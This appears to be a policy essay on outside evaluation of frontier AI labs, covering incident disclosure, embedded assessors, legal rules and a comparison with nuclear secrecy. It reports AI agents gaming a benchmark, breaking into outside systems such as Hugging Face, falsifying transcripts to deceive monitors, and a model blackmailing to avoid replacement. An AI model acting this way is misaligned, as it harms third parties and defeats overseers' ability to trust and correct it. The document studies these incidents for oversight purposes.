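- **Generation:** influencing which research happens and how.
- **Visibility:** controlling what people inside and outside the company can see.
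- **Perceived credibility:** shaping how far people trust the evidence.
- **Acknowledgment:** avoiding or limiting any admission that the risk exists.

Information tenting and the exit agreements both affect how visible information is. Ezell and Bucknall drew the categories from industries such as tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals, so the categories describe what AI companies might be tempted to do, and the companies may not have done all of it. The proposed remedies include protecting whistleblowers, limiting confidentiality and requiring companies to carry out experiments. The last of these matters because disclosure rules apply only to results that exist.

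In its most publicized delay, Anthropic took far longer to discover the problem than to disclose it afterward. On July 18, 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved murders and submitted a form that read, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

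Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), though Landymore gives October 8. Detection therefore took 72 days, and reporting took another nine or ten. The police called the combined delay "unacceptable".

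Claude's false tip did not harm the investigation. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so the police did not know about it. If a detective had followed up on it, most of the damage would probably have happened before Anthropic knew there was anything to report.

The two delays need different remedies. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) treats incident reporting as separate from other information sharing and wants precisely scoped rules for it. If a rule had required Anthropic to report within three days of discovery, the police would have heard about a week earlier, but still more than ten weeks after the tip. Faster detection requires better monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system Anthropic built after earlier incidents, which blocks a model when it tries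 to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. That system might not have stopped the tip, because the model was supposed to be using websites.

### Bad news that labs published

Much of what outsiders know about misbehaving models comes from the labs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 included the company's first detailed assessment of whether a model might act against its developers' intentions. In one fictional scenario, the model used blackmail to try to avoid being replaced. Fortune (2025) contrasted this full report, released at the model's launch, with Google's and OpenAI's delayed or missing reports. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior by its models.

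Anthropic disclosed the false tip in a wider report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company withheld the names of the affected organizations and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions and affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had already disclosed the incident, and Anthropic added its own account of what the model had done.

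Anthropic's most damaging disclosure was that its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic found three incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The victims might never have discovered the break-ins themselves. When Anthropic notified the first organizations on July 27, two had not noticed anything, according to Quartz (2026).

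That search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, which happened in January. Anthropic's staff came across it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. At one minute each, those reviews would have taken one person more than 75 working years. Claude found nothing else as serious, but it was judging the conduct of other Claude models and could have shared their blind spots.

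## Who outside the labs can examine frontier AI models, and on what terms?

Anthropic's own search missed the break-in, and its staff found it only because they were preparing for a review by METR, a nonprofit. What reviewers can find themselves depends largely on what a lab agrees to show them. In 2026, several labs began letting reviewers work inside the companies.

### Testing a model before release

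Outside evaluators used to receive a finished or nearly finished model shortly before the public did. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveyed AI companies about safety, that it had given outside evaluators early versions of its o3 model as well as the release candidates.

A test of this kind can leave the main question unanswered. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. When METR excluded those attempts, it got 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust, and relied partly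 on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

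METR was also somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents and the company had shared them. By then, agents in OpenAI's training runs had been messaging each other on unsanctioned boards since May, as the company disclosed in August. OpenAI had given METR the model and answers to a questionnaire, but not the training records where an evaluator might have found those messages.

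Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models miss harm during internal deployment and weaknesses in a company's own monitoring. Apollo thinks these tests could not have caught the most serious incident of that summer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks each agent to exploit a given software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. Some had impossible tasks because the flaws they were given could not be exploited. While looking for a way to cheat, these agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there, and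 about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked, not to steal answers. They had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they expected the program to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. They attacked another company largely to get around this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

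The agents also learned to falsify their own records. One technique made a transcript show a harmless command while the agent ran a different one. METR found altered commands in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small tests, but METR could not rule out larger deceptions it had missed.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

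OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and agreed on seven questions with METR. Six closely resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehavior. METR did not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether it fitted a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone else. It also left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure.

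The original plan gave METR's investigators two days. METR pointed out gaps in the data in its first drafts, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. The investigators started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received nearly 1,200, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They then learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken to be a stage in a project, was the name of an agent that had been organizing the work of hundreds of others.

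To read all the transcripts in six days, three people would each have had to get through about 72 a day, and many ran to millions of words or word fragments. So they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR warned that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. Many of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the incident, so they might have shared the blind spots of the agents they were checking.

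Other outsiders could verify only parts of this account. Hugging Face's own records of the attack agree with METR's transcripts on when it shut the agents out, but they do not include the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of that reasoning, although METR's private report to the company had contained more than a hundred. Thorsten Holz, a German computer security researcher, has argued in *Science* that outsiders could not discover or reproduce recent incidents of this kind. He is clearly right that they could not reproduce this one, since OpenAI had locked away the main model. His claim about discovery is less certain, because a victim may notice an intrusion without knowing what caused it.

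METR also admitted that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their substantive conclusions.

### Moving inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators, known as embedded assessors, ongoing access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on September 12. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month by the AI policy research group GovAI, argues that working on site can give evaluators deeper access under tighter security. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

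Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It can't veto publication, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

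OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside them.

| Assessor and host | Access | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto; redaction in narrow categories |
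| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; METR sets priorities within it | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Four agreed claims about whether models work against their developers | Two reports; limits on using what employees say |
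| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected internal tests | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Redaction; nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Monitoring and debugging of training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model. Outsiders have the least other evidence about such models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access. Transluce may request more access during the pilot. OpenAI will decide whether to grant it, but Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so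 readers will at least know what the assessors could not examine.

Apollo agreed to publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This protects OpenAI from having to answer for one employee's mistake or guess. But if that employee is the only person who knows about a problem, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to explain such limits as essential.

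NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce agreed that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but thought they broke the promise. OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027.

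Labs limit outside access for the same commercial and security reasons that they withhold information from the public. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key it used to access public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators who work on a lab's own laptops have less reason to store the lab's secrets on their own systems.

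### A report that Parliament could not read

METR began its first major assessment from inside Anthropic in August and published it on November 5. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. These redaction terms were broader than those the company had announced three weeks before publication.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They interviewed its staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised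 them.

The main measurement was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before for Anthropic's models alone, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

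Readers could not examine much of the evidence for these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have read it differently.

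On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. The company refused on December 4. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the material was highly commercially sensitive, and acknowledged that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that the risk of helping competitors was a reason not to publish the evidence, but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee in private. His proposal would meet Anthropic's stated objection if the committee could keep the report secret. Committee members would still need expert help to judge the evidence, and METR already knows it well.

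METR read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed. METR could publish that disagreement even though outsiders could not see all the evidence behind it.

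### Who pays the reviewers

METR accepts free access and computing from the companies but no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce's terms with OpenAI are similar. The Hugging Face investigators could not have sorted through so many transcripts without free computing. METR has other sources of money, and raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

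Independence also depends on personal ties and the power to act. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges notes that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

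That last point weakens Anthropic's comparison of METR's staff with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, because they have legal powers. METR can publish criticism, as it did about the redactions and the warning threshold, but it can't order Anthropic to change anything. It is in a weaker position than the nuclear safety board, because the energy secretary must publicly answer the board's formal recommendations.

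Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in those businesses trusting the technology.

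Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models under voluntary agreements with the labs. In 2025 the American center found two flaws that OpenAI had missed in its ChatGPT Agent. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day.

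Government staff can also test for dangers that a lab may not legally be able to study in full. Nuclear weapons information is Restricted Data, so a company without cleared staff can't write a complete test or grade the answers. Since 2024, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, have tested Anthropic's models. They also drew up a list of warning signs that they could share with company staff who had no access to weapons secrets. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separates dangerous questions from ordinary ones about nuclear power or medicine, and reported 96% accuracy in early tests. The public can't check the list.

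The British institute has published research on frontier models, and in 2026 it disclosed the tests in which Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organizations. TechCrunch reported in July 2026 that little of the American review is public. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". When a government publishes nothing, the company being tested can largely decide what the public learns. The classified process for measuring cyber capabilities, which the White House ordered in June, will probably add to what outsiders can't see.

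### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and to state the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model. It doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from these documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

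Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and includes loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, which the attack on Hugging Face did not. A model's deception of its developer can count if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. It is unclear whether the agents' falsified transcripts qualify.

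New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. It takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union goes further by making some access a legal requirement. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent evaluators, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. They also send detailed reports to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and impose fines. A lab can't lawfully refuse these demands, though it can end an outside evaluator's contract.

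Employees can sometimes report what a company leaves out. SB 53 protects staff who work on assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An engineer who finds a problem outside their own job may have to rely on more general laws. Embedded assessors aren't the lab's employees, so their freedom to speak depends mainly on their contracts. EU whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

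### Auditors by December 31

Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that they must hire auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

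An auditor can give very different degrees of confidence depending on how much it takes on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline |
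| 2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the whole company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Take still fewer of the company's claims on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's access at Anthropic seems closest to level 2. In its Hugging Face investigation, METR had deep access to one incident but relied heavily on OpenAI for the data, so that investigation falls somewhere between the first two levels. Even at level 2, an auditor could miss something that a company deliberately hid.

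Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of only checking the company's, and to disclose their financial relationships. They also propose waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry, and a body to supervise auditors, like the one that oversees American accounting firms. An audit would lapse when its assumptions stopped being true, which could happen within days if a company changed its model. Several coauthors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could gain work from mandatory audits but know from experience what companies refuse to show.

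## How far does the comparison between weapons secrecy and AI confidentiality hold?

AI auditors have the same weakness as cleared reviewers of weapons plants, because the organization they are judging decides much of what they see. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that people have compared AI to more than fifty things, but that the comparison with nuclear weapons seems to have become dominant. Secrecy can affect the review of AI and nuclear weapons in similar ways even if AI is less destructive.

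| | Nuclear weapons programs | Frontier AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Who can impose silence | Governments, under criminal law | Companies, mainly by contract |
| Who can compel disclosure | Courts and legislatures, often decades later | The EU, and California for some reports; most other access is voluntary |
| Who judges safety | Usually the agency that builds the weapons | The lab, with evaluators it invites |
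| How many developers | One program per country | Several competing companies |
| What outsiders can examine | Debris and fallout, but not the weapon | Released models, but not internal ones |
| What a thief needs | A design, rare materials and large factories | A copy of a file and enough computers to run it |

### Prison, contracts and secret rules

A weapons scientist who reveals Restricted Data can go to prison. An AI employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement is more likely to face a lawsuit or, under OpenAI's old exit terms, lose valuable shares. No lab can make it a crime for a former employee to call its model dangerous, but criminal law does protect labs against theft. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes the case of a Google employee who, according to the indictment, pasted secret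 AI code into a notes app, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account.

The US government is now adding secrecy of its own. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the White House had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models but would not disclose its contents or who had seen them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the big companies had read it and that open-source developers had largely been left out. The framework was still unpublished in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Companies can follow rules that are kept from the public, but independent scientists need to read those rules to judge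 whether they are strict enough.

The comparison is closest on the question of who judges safety. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Transformer that AI companies both "do the homework and grade the homework", as the AEC did. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government define hazard levels for AI, as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities, and that independent examiners work inside the companies. The examiners are more important than the hazard levels, because the Energy Department applies its levels to plants it runs itself.

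AI labs also have competitors, while the AEC had none in the United States. A rival lab has the expertise to recognize reckless work and a commercial reason to point it out. It has less reason to criticize a practice that every lab follows, or to support rules that would bind the whole industry.

### What users can find

Nobody outside the weapons program could test a hydrogen bomb, but anyone with an account can test a released AI model. The number of users matters because some faults are rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million conversations. The chance that a lab sees this at least once in 10,000 test conversations is:

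1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

Ten million conversations with the public would produce about ten cases, but users might not report any of them. If users recognize and report one case in a hundred, the chance of even one report is about 10%.

Public use of a model can still reassure reviewers. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage people's work in ways that later led to a catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. METR also noted some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

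Reviewers have no such record for a model that only the lab's staff use, so they must test it themselves, which requires the lab's consent. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not yet make one hard to detect and shut down.

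The companies had no right to approve the public report. But until they approved the use of their confidential information, any of them could have left the project without METR disclosing it. If a company had left because of bad results, readers would not have known that it had taken part.

### Harms that leave a trace elsewhere

Fallout lands on people downwind whether or not the government admits to a test, and anyone with a detector can measure it. Some AI harms also leave evidence with outsiders. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack by OpenAI's agents. But two of the first organizations Anthropic told about break-ins by its models had noticed nothing.

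Anthropic's February report listed eight ways sabotage by a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The table groups them by who outside the lab might hold evidence, and adds attacks on other organizations.

| Harm | Who outside might hold evidence |
|---|---|
| Attack on another organization | The victim, whose records may show what happened but not why |
| Model copies itself to outside computers | Whoever owns or rents out the computers |
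| Hidden weakness planted in software | Anyone who can read the code, if the lab releases it |
| Sabotage of research at another AI developer | That developer, if it can tell sabotage from ordinary mistakes |
| Bad advice to a government on purpose | The government, with the same difficulty |
| Corrupted training data for a later model | Nobody at first; perhaps users of the later model |
| Deliberately poor or sabotaged safety research | Nobody |
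| Unauthorized agents on the lab's own computers | Nobody, unless they attack someone else |

METR found significant weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning about three of the eight: subtly poor safety research, corrupted training data and bad advice to governments. Outsiders would struggle to detect any of these. If a model quietly does bad safety research, the only evidence may be the research itself and the transcripts of the model's work, which the lab holds.

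A lab's records are also easier to change than physical evidence such as contaminated soil or the strontium-90 that stays in a tooth for decades. A company can delete transcripts, and OpenAI's agents had learned to falsify theirs. A law requiring labs to preserve their records and let an outsider hold copies would help, but an investigator would still need to know which of millions of transcripts to read.

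### The case for locking down the labs

Aschenbrenner wants AI labs to adopt much of the secrecy that Groves imposed on the Manhattan Project. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, but a model's weights are the finished product. He thinks protecting a lab's secret training methods is even more urgent, because they could help China as much as having ten times more computing power.

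In 2024 Aschenbrenner found the labs badly unprepared. Thousands of people had access to their most important secrets, with almost no background checks. Google DeepMind rated its own security at the lowest level on its scale, roughly equivalent to level 1 on RAND's. By 2025 the company reported only level 2. Aschenbrenner proposed security clearances, constant monitoring, research in secure rooms, and strict limits on what each researcher knew. He believed only a government could provide this level of protection, partly because it can threaten people with prison.

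He also argues that a longer lead would make AI development safer. If the United States were one or two years ahead, its developers could pause for six months to solve a problem with a dangerous model. With a lead of only a month or two, they would feel pressure to skip the work. The argument assumes that developers with a long lead would use it for safety work. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, but the United States tested and used the bomb after Germany had surrendered.

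Critics say that such strict security would slow research. Aschenbrenner replied that a country making 90% of the progress and keeping it is better off than one making all of it and losing it to spies. But *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that security strong enough to stop a state would also greatly slow safety research, which would use up some of the time gained by secrecy. An industry group of about 40 people, described in the talk *Security*, set out to make RAND's highest security level an option for American labs within three years.

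Aschenbrenner's claim about training methods has become harder to assess. Shlegeris points out that openly available models are not far behind the leading ones, although their developers have less computing power and worse data. That suggests the labs' secrets are worth less than Aschenbrenner thought. But developers of open models probably trained them partly on the output of closed ones, so they may have copied the results without learning the methods.

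Aschenbrenner also cited the secrecy over Fermi's graphite measurement, though it probably did less to stop the German bomb than he claimed.

### A government project

In another chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would take charge of developing the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He expected leading labs to merge, more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. Later in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build advanced AI. Gibbons recounts that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

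Aschenbrenner wanted to copy only parts of the Manhattan Project. He wrote that the government probably shouldn't hide an AI project from Congress, and suggested that the Senate confirm its key officials. That would restore some political oversight, but senators could not check the technical work without experts who were free to criticize the project.

To supply the missing checks, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends formal ways to dissent, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and emergency pauses that either technical staff or leaders could start. Groves had told people to bypass all channels if something might delay the bomb, whereas this plan would let staff bypass them to pause the work. It would work only if staff had enough information to recognize a danger, which Oak Ridge's chemists lacked. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's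 work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, examines how such a project could succeed or fail. The published version is redacted, so outsiders can't fully review it.

Dubach (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by May 2026 the labs had not merged and Congress had not provided the trillions of dollars Aschenbrenner expected. Most of the technical and infrastructure forecasts Dubach checked had held up better, and the deadline for a government project has not passed. The idea also has new supporters with different motives. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues for public ownership because he doesn't trust wealthy executives with such power. But the AEC was publicly owned and still kept the Utah ranchers from seeing its veterinarians' reports.

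### The case against training in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, once shared the worry that openness would speed up a dangerous race. He explains why he changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as good as the best people at every mental task.

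Kokotajlo expects a lab that builds AGI to hide it for months while using it to speed up the lab's research. A few dozen people would have to find out whether the AGI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one might leak. He thinks this arrangement is especially dangerous because some faults would lead a model to stop people from noticing or fixing them, and a single such fault in a powerful system could be catastrophic.

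He compares this with a wartime worry that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. A small group of physicists did the calculations in secret and correctly concluded that it would not. Their success may not count much against Kokotajlo, because they could calculate from known laws, and AI researchers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will end up with after training. Bravo's designers also had the laws of physics, yet they underestimated its yield by more than half.

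He replies to Aschenbrenner that secrecy may keep information from the public even if it fails to stop spies. The Manhattan Project hid the bomb from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union. However, it seems to have kept its secrets from Germany and Japan, the countries it was meant to keep them from. Publishing a method also gives it to every company and government, including those without good spies.

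The two men disagree mainly about who should be able to judge the work, and less about weights. Kokotajlo wanted to keep weights away from terrorists but give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models that labs use internally. He also wanted labs to publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough, and let employees criticize it without asking permission. With that many researchers, some would leak, so the plan only works if they can use a model but not copy it.

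In July 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues went further in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which proposes delaying AI that far exceeds human ability until 2040 and making all AI research public. The accompanying *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* calls for publishing nearly all code and training methods but keeping weights and some data secret. It assumes an agreement allowing the United States and China to inspect each other's work.

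The plan gives rough estimates of how much progress in training methods would leak under different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share leaked |
|---|---|
| Nearly all research is public | About 67% |
| Researchers work inside a secure site but can go home; auditors publish redacted reports | About 47% |
| Researchers and auditors can't leave the site or send information out | About 14% |

If these guesses are right, ordinary compartments would prevent less than a third of the leaks that full openness would cause. Stopping most of those leaks would require stricter isolation than Los Alamos had. Aschenbrenner could reply that trading firms already protect secrets that someone could pass on in an hour's conversation, and that only dozens of people need to know the details of a new training method. The people who made the plan's estimates acknowledge that they are not security experts.

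### Guarding the weights while sharing the evidence

A description of a model's behavior does not contain its weights, whereas the ash from Bravo was a sample of the bomb. Weights also take up far more data than reports, so a limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model without holding up reports. The transparency plan would limit research centers to sending out about one megabyte per second, enough for more than 150,000 words of text every second. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take nearly 12 days to steal, even if the thief controlled the whole connection. Because the limit would not prevent theft, the plan would also record all outgoing data in a public database.

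A training method may fit in a few pages, so limiting the volume of data cannot protect it, and labs have to decide which evidence would reveal it. Test results and descriptions of incidents usually reveal little. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from its February sabotage report, four of them to protect intellectual property. It judged that publishing them would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November report was more revealing, because details of what speeds up research help competitors for the same reason they help reviewers.

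A company can sometimes give a narrow answer to an important safety question without describing how its models work. For its report in early 2026, METR asked four companies whether their models could reason in a form that people can't read, and all four said they did not use such designs. But an answer about one model may not apply to the company's next model.

Narrow questions also reveal only the dangers someone has already thought of. A METR staff member explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* that evaluators had to show in advance how each question related to the risk, and could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

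Under full publication, companies might avoid tests that could embarrass them, as the transparency plan concedes. The METR staff member also acknowledges that publishing everything would destroy very valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China.

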